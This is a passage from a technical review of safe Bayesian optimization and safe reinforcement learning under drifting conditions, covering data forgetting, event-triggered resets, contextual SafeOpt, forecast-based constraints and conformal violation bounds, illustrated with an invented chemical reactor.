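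Both analyses assume the algorithm knows $r$. In simulations, Bogunovic and colleagues found that overestimating it raised regret slowly, while underestimating it did little harm at first but then raised regret rapidly. The effective rate also rises when operators take readings less often. By Mandl and Kekkonen's formula, a rate of 0.01 between daily trials becomes $1 - 0.99^7 \approx 0.068$ between weekly ones.

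Forgetting old data also helped in tests on real data, where the model is only approximate. Bogunovic and colleagues tested algorithms that had to pick the warmest of 46 temperature sensors in an office building every ten minutes, using recorded data. The version that kept all its data did well briefly, then deteriorated until it barely beat random choice. Gradual forgetting did best, ahead of resetting every 15 rounds. On motorway traffic data, gradual forgetting beat the version without forgetting on most test days but only matched it on days when the fastest stretches of road hardly changed.

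### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

Iten and colleagues apply resets and sliding windows to systems that move from state to state. Both their algorithms learn a model of the dynamics from recorded episodes and use it to choose a policy. R-OMBRL empties its data buffer every $H$ episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps only the latest $w$. The acronym stands for optimistic model-based reinforcement learning. "Optimistic" means that the algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to the expected return, which is the total reward in an episode:

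$$\pi_n = \arg\max_\pi\ \big[\,J(\pi,\mu) + \lambda\,\Sigma(\pi,\mu)\,\big]$$

$J$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under the average model $\mu$, $\Sigma$ is the model's uncertainty along the trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. This rule optimizes return without a safety constraint, so it can steer the system toward dangerous states where the model is very uncertain.

Their result on regret follows from the bound on drift bias described earlier. If the algorithm retains at most $p$ episodes, where $p$ is $H$ or $w$, the total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

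$$N\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_p^3}{p}} \;+\; \gamma_p\,p^{3/2}\,P_N$$

where $P_N$ is the total change in the dynamics and $\gamma_p$ the information term. The first part falls as the model gets more data, and the second rises as that data gets older. With $H$ proportional to $\gamma_N^{1/4}\sqrt{N}$, the bound becomes $\gamma_N^{11/8}(1+P_N)N^{3/4}$. The average regret then tends to zero if the total change grows only slowly, for example as the logarithm of $N$.

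Steady wear does not satisfy that condition. If the dynamics change by $c$ in every episode, $P_N$ is about $cN$. Ignoring the information term, the best $H$ is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{c}$, and the bound on average regret levels off at a value proportional to $c^{1/4}$. If the drift is 100 times slower, the best interval is ten times longer, but this bound only falls to about a third.

The algorithms can choose policies without knowing how much the system has drifted. Drift can make the predicted return wrong, but Iten and colleagues' bound on that error is the same for every policy, so it does not change how the algorithm ranks them. A safety rule, however, compares a prediction with a fixed limit, so the size of the error matters.

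In simulations of a pendulum, a two-legged running robot and a one-legged hopping robot, the motors gradually lost strength. Both algorithms accumulated much less regret than a version that kept all its data, although the methods performed similarly while the motors were still at full strength. The researchers also taught a remote-controlled car to slide into a parking space and reduced its maximum throttle from episode 14 onwards. After 30 episodes, the car parked successfully with R-OMBRL but not with the version that kept all its data.

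These results show that stale data can ruin a controller and that deleting it helps, but not how to choose the interval for a new plant, because the researchers tuned $H$ and $w$ for the experiments. The researchers also partly reset the neural networks' parameters, so deleting data was not the only change from the baseline. They leave abrupt and cyclic changes to future work.

### Resetting only when a reading contradicts the model

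A fixed schedule deletes good data when nothing has changed and keeps bad data when a change falls between resets. The algorithm in *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* treats the system as unchanging until a reading is too far from the prediction. It resets when

$$|y_t - \mu_{t-1}(x_t)| \;>\; \kappa_n\big(\sigma_{t-1}(x_t) + \sigma_n\big), \qquad \kappa_n = \sqrt{2\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{3\,\delta_B}}$$

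where $n$ is the number of rounds since the last reset and $\pi$ is the usual constant. The right-hand side allows for the model's uncertainty and for the sensor noise. If the system never changes and the model is correct, the probability of any false alarm is at most $\delta_B$. No corresponding limit applies to the probability of missing a real change.

The algorithm does not require the user to specify a rate of drift, and it did well in tests of performance. In a one-dimensional problem with two abrupt changes, its total regret was 56, compared with 313 for resets at fixed intervals and 705 for a method that ignored change. It also had the lowest regret in a slowly changing problem, at 86 compared with 154 and 136 for the other two methods. But when the noise variance was as large as the variance of the function, it missed the second abrupt change about half the time.

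Changing $\delta_B$ made little difference to regret. At a drift rate of 0.03, raising $\delta_B$ from 0.005 to 0.5 increased the average number of resets from 6.4 to 10.3, but regret stayed between 269 and 280. Late alarms and false alarms both reduce performance somewhat, so trading one for the other has little net effect. On a reactor, however, a missed change can destroy the equipment, whereas a false alarm wastes a few trials.

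### Event-Triggered SafeOpt

Event-Triggered SafeOpt, or ETSO, adds this test to the practical version of SafeOpt. Holzapfel and colleagues first let SafeOpt search for a fixed number of rounds and then use the certified setting with the highest predicted performance. The test runs after every trial in both phases. When it detects a change, ETSO takes these steps:

1. It switches to a backup controller and measures its performance.
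2. It deletes all data except this reading and the one that raised the alarm.
3. It sets a new safety threshold relative to the backup's performance, and the search starts again from the backup.

The threshold changes because safety here means performing not much worse than the backup, whose performance may also have changed. A reactor's temperature limit is fixed, so an operator would have to skip setting a new threshold in the third step.

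Holzapfel and colleagues derive safety from four assumptions. First, the system stays in one mode (condition) for a minimum time between changes. Second, the backup controller and its close neighbours are safe in every mode. Third, the test detects every relevant change. Fourth, the controller in use when a change occurs remains safe during the first trial afterwards. The system is then stationary between changes, so SafeOpt's ordinary theorem applies to each stretch separately.

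The proof is short because its assumptions cover most of what would need proving. It assumes that changes are detected, although the formula behind the test limits only false alarms. The assumption about the backup is also demanding. On the invented plant, it would require a feed rate that is safe with clean or fouled cooling surfaces, with either feedstock and after any pump fault. The plant can always retreat to such a setting if engineers have one, but if a fault makes the backup unsafe, the plant will still retreat to it after a correct alarm.

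The original threshold grows with every round, so the test would gradually miss more changes. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore scaled it by hand, multiplying the term for model uncertainty by 3/4 and the noise term by 1/4. On the invented plant, after 20 readings at one feed rate and with $\delta_B = 0.1$, this reduces the threshold from 5.3 to 1.8 degrees. The scaling also breaks the limit on false alarms, because noise alone would trigger the test at about one reading in 13 even if the plant never changed.

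### What the quadcopter tests show

Holzapfel and colleagues tested ETSO by using it to tune four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie 2.1, a small quadcopter. They scored each flight by how closely the quadcopter passed a series of waypoints. They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that stopped searching after a fixed number of rounds and one that never stopped.

In the simulations, each run had 60 rounds and the change came at round 30. The most dangerous change multiplied the gains of the attitude controller, which keeps the quadcopter level, by 0.65. The hardware runs used a factor of 0.40 and were shorter because of the battery.

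| Runs with a crash | Simulation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, search never stops | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| SafeOpt, search stops | 0 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| ETSO | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 |

The simulation shows that continuing a search with certificates from before a change is dangerous. It does not show that the alarm was needed to prevent a crash, because the version that stopped searching did not crash either. But ETSO performed better than that version after the change, and it searched again without crashing.

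The hardware result supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. A method that crashed in 20% of runs would still complete ten runs without a crash about 11% of the time. Holzapfel and colleagues also found that the gains used in one flight influenced the next despite a pause between them, so successive flights were not fully independent.

In two other tests, the flight path changed. When the quadcopter switched from a figure eight to an hourglass shape at the same height, performance hardly changed, and ETSO rightly kept its data. When the new path included changes in altitude, ETSO detected the difference, searched again and outperformed both versions of SafeOpt in simulation.

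In every experiment, the change came after ETSO had finished its first search and was repeating one well-measured setting, which is when the test is most sensitive. During a search, SafeOpt favors settings with wide confidence intervals, which raise the threshold. After a single reading at a feed rate of 4 on the invented plant, for example, the model's standard deviation at 6 is 0.48, so even the scaled test would not flag a reading at 6 that was ten degrees below the prediction. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold can be large during the search.

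### Slow drift and unseen changes

An abrupt change at the setting in use is the easiest to detect. Slow drift is harder because the model's predictions shift with it. In an earlier example, the margin at one feed rate fell from 0.9 to −0.05 over 20 daily readings while SafeOpt kept certifying that setting as safe. The first 19 readings average about 0.45, so the last should be about 0.50 below the prediction. The original threshold at that point is 0.53, so the test probably would not raise an alarm even on the day the reactor overheats.

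Noise in the readings may set off the test sooner. Even so, the reactor overheats before any alarm in roughly one campaign in three. The scaled threshold triggers an alarm after a fall of about four degrees or less, but it also causes frequent false alarms.

Slower drift does not let the test detect the change at a smaller loss of margin. The prediction is close to the average of all the readings, so it falls only about half as far as the margin. The margin therefore has to fall by about twice the threshold before the difference is large enough to trigger the test, whether that takes three weeks or most of a year. The test also examines each reading separately, so it does not account for ten readings in a row being lower than predicted. TVSafeOpt would have reduced its bound every day, even without an unexpected reading, provided its limit on the rate of change was correct.

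*Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* states that its test cannot detect changes away from the current setting. Suppose ETSO has certified feed rates from 2 to 6 on the invented plant and is taking readings near 2 when a hot spot forms that affects only rates above 5.5. The readings near 2 stay normal, so 6 stays certified, and the next trial at 6 overheats the reactor. This violates the assumption that the test detects every relevant change, and adjusting the threshold would not help.

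A sliding window offers some protection. If the last reading near 6 is older than the window, the certificate lapses and the algorithm has to approach that feed rate again from nearby settings. The window does not protect against a hot spot that formed more recently. An algorithm could use the test to respond to changes at the current setting and the window to limit how long certificates last elsewhere, but engineers would still have to choose the window's length.

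### Checking the model during operation

A test that needs the result of a whole trial will come too late if the system fails during that trial. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a controller that checks its model while the system is running and becomes more cautious if the model seems wrong.

The framework starts from an approximate model of the dynamics plus an unknown disturbance $d(x)$ that depends on the state $x$. A Gaussian process estimates the range of plausible disturbances at each state. The framework then treats safety as a game between the controller, which acts to keep the system within its limits, and the disturbance, which acts to push it out. The value of the game, $V(x)$, is the lowest margin the system will ever reach from state $x$ if both sides play optimally. States with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the safe set.

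A learning algorithm may take any action while $V(x)$ is positive. At the boundary, where $V(x) = 0$, a safe policy takes over and chooses the action that raises $V$ the most under the worst plausible disturbance. This ordinarily requires the range of disturbances to be correct throughout the safe set.

The framework's main theoretical result weakens that requirement. The states where $V(x) = \alpha$, for some $\alpha \ge 0$, form a contour around a region, and a trajectory can leave the region only by crossing the contour. If the true disturbance lies within its estimated range at every state on the contour, the safe policy can keep the system inside, even if the model is wrong elsewhere.

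This allows a response between ignoring a discrepancy and deleting everything. Suppose the measurements from a reactor don't match the model at states where $V$ is about 0.2 but do match it where $V$ is 0.5. The safe policy can then take over at 0.5 instead of at zero. The learning algorithm loses the outer part of the safe set but keeps the rest while the model is updated with the new data. ETSO would instead return to its backup and start again.

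The condition covers every state on the chosen contour, but measurements come only from states the system has visited, so the framework still relies on a Gaussian process to infer the rest. It models the disturbance as depending on the state but not on time, and it keeps the safety limits fixed. If a pump weakens in a way that matters only at high temperatures, a reactor running at low temperatures will produce no evidence against the old model, and the controller will keep using the original boundary.

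## Measuring or forecasting the cause of the change

A change detector can react only after a reading contradicts the model. If operators can measure what causes the change, they can respond before the next trial. For example, if the invented plant is cooled with river water, its margin at a given feed rate varies with the seasons, but may be the same every year when the river is at 10 °C. Contextual safe optimization adds such a measured condition, called the context, to the inputs of the safety function.

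### A fixed function with more inputs

If $z_t$ is the water temperature at trial $t$, the drifting margin becomes

$$g_t(x) = g(x, z_t)$$

The function on the right is fixed, and all the drift comes from $z_t$, which a thermometer measures. The stationarity assumption now applies to $g(x,z)$, so the same feed rate and water temperature must always give the same margin.

The contextual version of SafeOpt that Berkenkamp and colleagues describe multiplies a kernel over settings by a kernel over contexts:

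$$k\big((x,z),(x',z')\big) = k_x(x,x')\,k_z(z,z')$$

Suppose the temperature kernel for the invented plant has a length scale of 10 °C. After one reading of 1.5 at a feed rate of 4 and 10 °C, the model estimates 1.31 for the same feed rate at 15 °C, with a lower bound of 0.35 at two standard deviations. At 20 °C the estimate is 0.90 and the bound is −0.69. So the operators can keep the feed rate at 4 while the river warms to 15 °C, but they need new readings on the way to 20 °C. This formula ignores the date, unlike the kernel over time, so a reading from last January counts fully this January if the water is equally cold.

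In each round, the algorithm observes the context and chooses a trial by SafeOpt's usual rule from the certified set for that context. The reading updates one model that covers all contexts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe in the context in which it takes place, and the recommended setting for each context $z$ eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable one. "Eventually" depends on $n(z)$, the number of trials that have taken place in that context:

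$$\frac{n(z)}{\beta^2\,\gamma_{n(z)}(z)} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\big(|\bar R_0(S_0(z))| + 1\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This is SafeOpt's condition applied to each context separately, so the threshold of about 5,400 for the invented plant applies at every water temperature. Readings in other contexts raise the requirement, because they increase $\beta$. In practice, readings in one context also improve the model's predictions in others, which speeds up the search considerably, but the bound does not account for this.

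The theorem's safety guarantee still needs a known safe setting for each context that occurs. Engineers can supply one for each context, or the model can infer one from similar contexts, as it did at 15 °C. Stopping to ask an expert helps only if the plant is safe while it waits. The context must also stay the same for the whole trial. If the river warms from 15 to 20 °C during a week-long trial, a certificate for 15 °C does not cover the last days.

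### A rotating drive and a heated room

In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), König, Turchetta and colleagues applied the idea to a rotational drive, a motor that positions parts in industrial machines. They adapted GoOSE to tune three controller settings while limiting vibration and the largest position error. They changed the friction by wrapping elastic bands around the axis. The algorithm received the average motor torque as its context, since more friction requires more torque. The position error rose when the bands went on but returned close to normal within ten trials, and the algorithm adapted almost at once when the bands came off. No trial exceeded the limit on vibration or on position error.

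The drive had one cautious controller that was safe at every load and friction level tested, which many plants lack. König and colleagues also considered a constant multiplier of 3 sufficient in practice, so the absence of safety violations is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

In *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning*, Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues (2019) tuned a radiator controller once a day, using the morning's outdoor temperature as the context. They simulated a 25-square-metre room with one heating season of measurements from Zug, Switzerland. The objective they minimized gave equal weight to warm-up time, overshoot, valve movement and the controller's output, a proxy for energy use.

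Over the season, the median combined cost was 32% lower than with the fixed settings Siemens uses. This is not a 32% saving in energy or money. The reduction was 28% without safety constraints, because the search tried some very poor settings early on, and 24% without constraints or context. Fiducioso and colleagues limited warm-up time, overshoot and valve movement but report no count of violations, so the result is stronger evidence of the method's performance than of its safety.

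### Causes nobody measures and conditions nobody has seen

König and colleagues also ran their algorithm without the context. In one simulation, the drive's moment of inertia doubled after 100 trials and returned to its original value after another 100. The heavier load damped vibration, so the algorithm certified aggressive controllers. When the lighter load returned, the algorithm kept using those controllers and repeatedly broke both limits, although it had learned that load correctly in the first 100 trials. The model's confidence intervals became unreliable because the two loads gave such different readings at the same settings. With the context, ten repetitions of the same simulation produced no violations.

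Slow drift had a similar effect. As the drive's damping rose by 30% over 300 trials, the algorithm without a context used settings that were no longer safe. König and colleagues prevented this by using time as the context, which amounts to the gradual forgetting described earlier.

On the invented plant, measuring the river's temperature but not the fouling could be worse than measuring neither. Suppose ten readings at one feed rate last January averaged 1.0, and fouling has since reduced the margin by 0.02 a week. The true margin this January is −0.04. The water is as cold as last year, so the model gives the old readings full weight. Even after a new reading of −0.04, its lower bound at two standard deviations is 0.84, and the plant keeps overheating. A model with a short time length scale would have given last January's readings little weight and required new ones.

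Engineers could add time as an input, but they would again have to judge how fast the margin can drift. They could also look for a stand-in for the fouling, such as the heat the cooling surfaces transfer per degree of temperature difference. A stand-in may respond to the settings as well as to the cause. König and colleagues estimated the drive's load from noise in its speed signal and treated values within 0.15 of each other as the same load. In the simulation without context, the same light load gave an average value of 1.83 in the first phase and 2.0 in the last, so their rule would have treated it as two different loads.

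A measured context can also take a value that has never occurred before. Fiducioso and colleagues give the example of a search run entirely at an outdoor temperature of +5 °C, which then drops to −5 °C. If the algorithm does not use outdoor temperature as a context, its uncertainty does not increase after the drop, and it may choose an unsafe setting. Including the temperature widens the confidence intervals, and the certified set can shrink to the initial controller. The safety of that controller in the new weather is still an assumption.

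The model may also assume that conditions affect the system more smoothly than they do. In the heated room, the best controller settings changed sharply at about −3 °C, where the building's heating system alters the temperature of the water it supplies. If a safety margin jumped in the same way, a smooth kernel fitted to data from milder days would not predict the jump.

### Comparing the forecast change with the capacity to adapt

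Some causes cannot be measured directly. A car merging onto a motorway has no sensor for how aggressive the surrounding drivers are, but this can be inferred from how they move. Several reinforcement learning methods from 2026 train a neural network to turn recent transitions into a short list of numbers, $\hat z_t$, that helps predict the next state. They use this list as the context and forecast it with another model.

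Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses the forecast to decide when a learning agent should become more cautious. The forecast change over the next ten context updates is

$$A_t = \|\hat z_{t+10} - \hat z_t\|$$

The agent's capacity to adapt, $C$, comes from training. Tomashevskiy collects the changes after which the agent's violation rate stayed below a tolerated level during a set recovery period, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the ratio of the two and the resulting limit on risk are

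$$\rho_t = \frac{A_t}{C}, \qquad \tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \rho_t - 1)$$

The agent may take an action only if its predicted risk is at most $\tau_t$. Suppose the capacity is 0.4, the normal limit $\tau_0$ is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.2. A forecast change of 0.3 gives a ratio of change to capacity of 0.75, and the limit stays at 0.30. A forecast change of 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.5 and lowers the limit to 0.20, which blocks an action with a predicted risk of 0.25. A shield then replaces the blocked action with the permitted action that has the lowest predicted risk, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted. During training, the agent can also receive a penalty for risky actions whenever the ratio exceeds 1.

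The capacity is a weak measure of what the agent can handle because its formula includes only the changes that the agent coped with. If the agent recovered from 30 of 100 changes of about the same size, the formula leaves out the 70 failures. The distance $A_t$ also ignores direction, so a shift to lighter traffic may trigger as much caution as an equal shift to heavier traffic.

The method also treats the capacity as fixed, because the published algorithm calibrates $C$ from training runs and never updates it. Tomashevskiy cites evidence that neural networks can lose their ability to learn over time. If the true capacity in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.2, a forecast change of 0.3 would exceed it by half, but the calculated ratio would stay at 0.75 and the agent would take no extra care. Although the method allows the environment to change, it assumes that the means of recovery do not,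 which is equally doubtful for a human crew.

Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, varying the sensor noise and the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic. Each version had ten runs of 20,000 steps, and the traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step. The table gives the share of steps with a collision or a dangerously small gap.

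| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 8.40% | 6.98% |
| Training penalty only | 5.60% | 4.15% | 5.98% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.35% | 3.08% |
| Penalty and shield | 4.40% | 5.35% | 4.02% |

The full method had the fewest violations soon after a switch, but the difference between it and the shield alone was well within the confidence intervals. The shield alone did better on the other two measures.

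Some of these figures do not fit their definitions, because the first column is an average over stretches of 1,000 steps but exceeds the worst such stretch for the penalty alone and for the shield alone. The first column is also a poor test of recovery after a switch, because about 500 more switches follow within the same 1,000 steps. Without a safety mechanism, the violation rate was almost the same soon after a switch as much later. Such frequent random switching probably also leaves little to forecast ten steps ahead.

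The comparison lacks a shield with a constant risk limit, so it does not show whether the ratio itself prevented any violations. It also does not fully cover driving performance, which extra caution could have reduced.

The theory shows that replacing a blocked action does not increase the predicted risk of the next step, provided the risk estimates rank actions correctly. This guarantee, which Tomashevskiy describes as local and conditional, does not prove that the car stays safe.

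### Forecasting the constraints themselves

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) comes closer to a safety proof. Its method, FC-Goal, assumes that the context changes only between episodes and in a predictable pattern. It forecasts a region of plausible contexts, sized so that a share $1-\alpha$ of recent contexts would have fallen inside. For each candidate sequence of actions, it cautiously estimates the clearance to other vehicles at each of the next $n$ steps. The true clearance at each step should fall below the estimate with probability at most $q$. FC-Goal accepts only sequences that keep enough estimated clearance in the worst plausible context, and brakes if it finds none.

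If these probabilities are correct and the method finds an acceptable sequence, the car keeps its required clearance for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$1 - \alpha - nq$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $q = 0.01$ and $n = 10$, this is 85%. The bound weakens quickly over longer periods. For 1,000 steps, the paper's formula adds up 100 such blocks and gives an upper bound of 15 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the region contains the true context with the stated probability, and past coverage supports this assumption only while contexts keep changing in the same way. The proof does not show that braking is safe when no acceptable sequence exists.

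In the merging simulator, collision rates fell by more than 90% at every switching frequency, for two learning algorithms with three runs each. With a 30% chance of a context change between episodes, the average rates were:

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint adapted to the current context | 2.74% |
| Forecast context, without a calibrated region | 2.03% |
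| Forecast context, with a calibrated region | 0.21% |

Knowing the current context helped much more than adding a forecast without a calibrated region. Allowing for forecast errors then removed about 90% of the remaining collisions. But the 0.21% collision rate was measured in one simulator, and the experiments did not check whether the theorem's probabilities were correct.

### Updating the capacity to adapt

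*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) addresses the fixed capacity. Its method, LILAC+, sets the capacity to the largest recent change after which the car returned to permitted actions without needing the fallback. If it has no record of such a recovery, it uses a cautious default. When the agent adapts less well, the estimate can fall, but only after older successes no longer count as recent. Until then, one lucky recovery can keep it high.

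LILAC+ requires each action to satisfy the capacity ratio constraint and two others. One adjusts the required gaps and closing speeds to the current and forecast traffic. The other divides the remaining safety budget, a limit on total cost, among the remaining steps. A budget of 10 with 100 steps left allows a cost of 0.1 per step, or less if the forecast is risky or the ratio exceeds 1.

In the merging simulator, the average number of violations was 165.1 without constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with LILAC+. Fixed constraints achieved most of the reduction. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the remaining violations but earned 8% less reward. The detector read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can infer its context.

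The accompanying argument shows that the chosen action satisfies the constraints whenever some action does. It does not show that the constraints are strict enough to prevent a collision. That depends on whether the contexts, forecasts and thresholds are correct.

### When the agent knows that its task has changed

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows when its task changes, so the agent does not have to detect the change. Continual reinforcement learning trains an agent on a series of tasks and tries to prevent it from forgetting the earlier ones. In one simulation, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly lost and regained a leg. In another, a robotic arm alternated between three tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

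The method, Safe EWC, subtracts a penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward and discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. The table compares it with an ordinary learning algorithm (PPO) and a safe one (CPO). All results are averages over five runs. Cost is the time above the speed limit for the runner and the tilt of the mug for the arm. Forgetting is how much reward drops when the algorithm returns to a task, relative to the improvement it made while learning that task.

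| Algorithm | Runner: cost | Runner: forgetting | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.24 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 496 | 0.59 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.18 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC had lower costs than CPO, though for the runner the difference was smaller than the variation between runs and tasks. With the arm, Safe EWC protected the mug largely because it failed to do the task.

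Even with information about when the task changed, the agents were not safe while they adapted. CPO tipped the mug more often when the arm first switched from closing a tap to pushing a button, and again when it returned to the button, although the rule about the mug never changed. Coursey and colleagues offer no safety proof. They treat safety as a limit on average cost. They leave open how to enforce limits that an agent must never break, and what happens when an agent detects a change late or not at all.

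## Bounding the share of violations instead of preventing each one

The safety proofs so far need limits that engineers often cannot justify, such as a bound on the norm of the safety function or on its daily change. Online conformal prediction needs neither bound. It widens a model's error bars after each mistake and narrows them after each success, which steers the long-run share of mistakes towards a chosen target. SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm from 2023, builds this rule into SafeOpt, but some of its trials may be unsafe.

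### A rule that corrects itself

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed the rule for forecasts such as the volatility of a share price. At each step, a model gives an interval for the next value. The interval depends on an error level $\alpha_t$, and a lower level means a wider interval. Once the true value is known, the level changes to

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

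Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the value and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

The proof needs no assumption about where the data come from. If the level falls below zero, the interval becomes the whole number line, which cannot miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and always misses. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up the updates gives

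$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma\,T}$$

With the values above and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so the bound comes within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 steps. A larger $\gamma$ reduces this number of steps but makes the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow.

### SAFE-BOCP

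Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use a similar rule to set SafeOpt's multiplier $\beta_t$. Their algorithm keeps a score $\Delta_t$ that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta(\text{err}_t - a), \qquad \beta_t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + \min(\max(\Delta_t, 0), 1)}{2}\right)$$

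Now $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if $g(x_t) < 0$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At a score of 0.95 the multiplier is 1.96. At zero or below, the multiplier is zero and the algorithm certifies any setting whose predicted margin is not negative. At 1 or above, the multiplier is infinite and only the initial safe set stays certified. The internal target $a$ is slightly stricter than the operators' target $\alpha$:

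$$a = \frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha - 1 - \frac{1-\Delta_1}{\eta}\right)$$

Suppose the operators of the invented plant plan 100 trials and accept overheating in at most 10% of them. With $\eta = 1$ and a starting score of 0.95, $a$ is about 0.09. If the third trial overheats, the campaign begins like this:

| Trial | Score | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.96 | safe |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.47 | safe |
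| 3 | 0.77 | 1.20 | overheats |
| 4 to 11 | 1.68, falling to 1.05 | infinite | safe, at a feed rate of 4 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 2.01 | exploration resumes |

One overheating costs eight trials at the old feed rate.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, if the readings of the safety margin are exact, the share of unsafe trials after all $T$ trials is certain to be at most $\alpha$. This holds even if the kernel is wrong and the norm is unknown, but the operators must fix $T$ in advance, start from a set that really is safe, and get a reading after every trial. The share can exceed $\alpha$ before the campaign ends, and in the example it is 33% after the third trial.

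The theorem allows any target above zero, but its proof works only if $a$ is not negative, which requires $T\alpha$ to be greater than 1. The guarantee therefore always permits at least one unsafe trial. The paper has no theorem about how good the final setting will be.

With noisy readings, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe if its reading falls below a threshold $\omega$ instead of zero. The share of truly unsafe trials then stays at or below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee requires independent noise and a known bound on the probability that a reading overstates the margin by $\omega$ or more. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 trials and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.33, so any reading within 3.3 degrees of the temperature limit counts as a violation.

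Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that estimates the noise bound from samples. For the same campaign, their formula requires more than five million noise samples to give 95% confidence in a usable bound.

### Experiments with wrong models

Zhang and colleagues first tested SAFE-BOCP with exact readings and a length scale three times too long, averaging the results over 1,000 runs. With 50 trials and a target violation rate of 30%, SAFE-BOCP stayed below the target throughout, while SafeOpt exceeded it for much of the search. SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5% of the best possible performance by trial 20, and SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by trial 25.

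When SafeOpt had the right kernel and a valid norm bound, none of its 20 trials was unsafe, and it reached about 83% of the best performance. SAFE-BOCP, with a target violation rate of 10%, reached 84.5%. An engineer who can justify SafeOpt's assumptions therefore gains little by accepting violations.

The researchers also simulated a chemical reactor with two settings, temperature and acidity, and noisy readings. A reaction was unsafe if its selectivity was lower than its yield. Over 50 trials, SAFE-BOCP met its probabilistic limit at every noise level. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound, met it only when the noise was large, because larger noise widens its confidence intervals and makes it more cautious.

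### Whether the guarantee survives drift

None of these experiments changed the safety function during a search, so the evidence on drift has to come from the proof. The proof adds up the scores and relies on only one fact about the plant, that a trial in the initial safe set never causes a violation. It therefore still holds if $g(x)$ becomes a time-varying margin $g_t(x)$, provided every setting in the initial safe set stays safe, however fast the margin changes elsewhere.

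This is less secure than what Gibbs and Candès relied on. An interval that covers the whole number line always contains the true value, but a feed rate of 4 is safe only while the plant's condition allows it. If the cooling surfaces foul until the reactor overheats at 4, an overheating at another feed rate sends the plant back to 4, where it overheats again. Each overheating raises the score, so the multiplier stays infinite and the algorithm keeps the feed rate at 4.

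*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) has the same weakness. Its algorithm switches from a task controller to a backup controller when the predicted safety is too low, and bounds the long-run share of steps on which the task controller acts despite a low safety value. The paper notes that the algorithm does not certify the backup controller.

The noisy version of SAFE-BOCP also assumes that its noise bound holds at every trial, but a drifting sensor like the one on plant D eventually violates that bound.

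### Comparing with what the old policy would have done

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, from July 2026, extends SAFE-BOCP to cases where safety means doing nearly as well as an established policy. In a clinical trial, a new treatment might be acceptable if the patient does at most $\omega$ worse than under standard care. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done under standard care, so the method estimates an upper bound $\hat U_t$ on that outcome from earlier patients. The safety function becomes

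$$g(x_t) = Y(x_t) - \hat U_t + \omega$$

where $Y(x_t)$ is the observed outcome. The bound may be too low with probability $\epsilon$, so the algorithm aims for a stricter violation rate of $(\alpha-\epsilon)/(1-\epsilon)$. With a target of 5% and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 4%.

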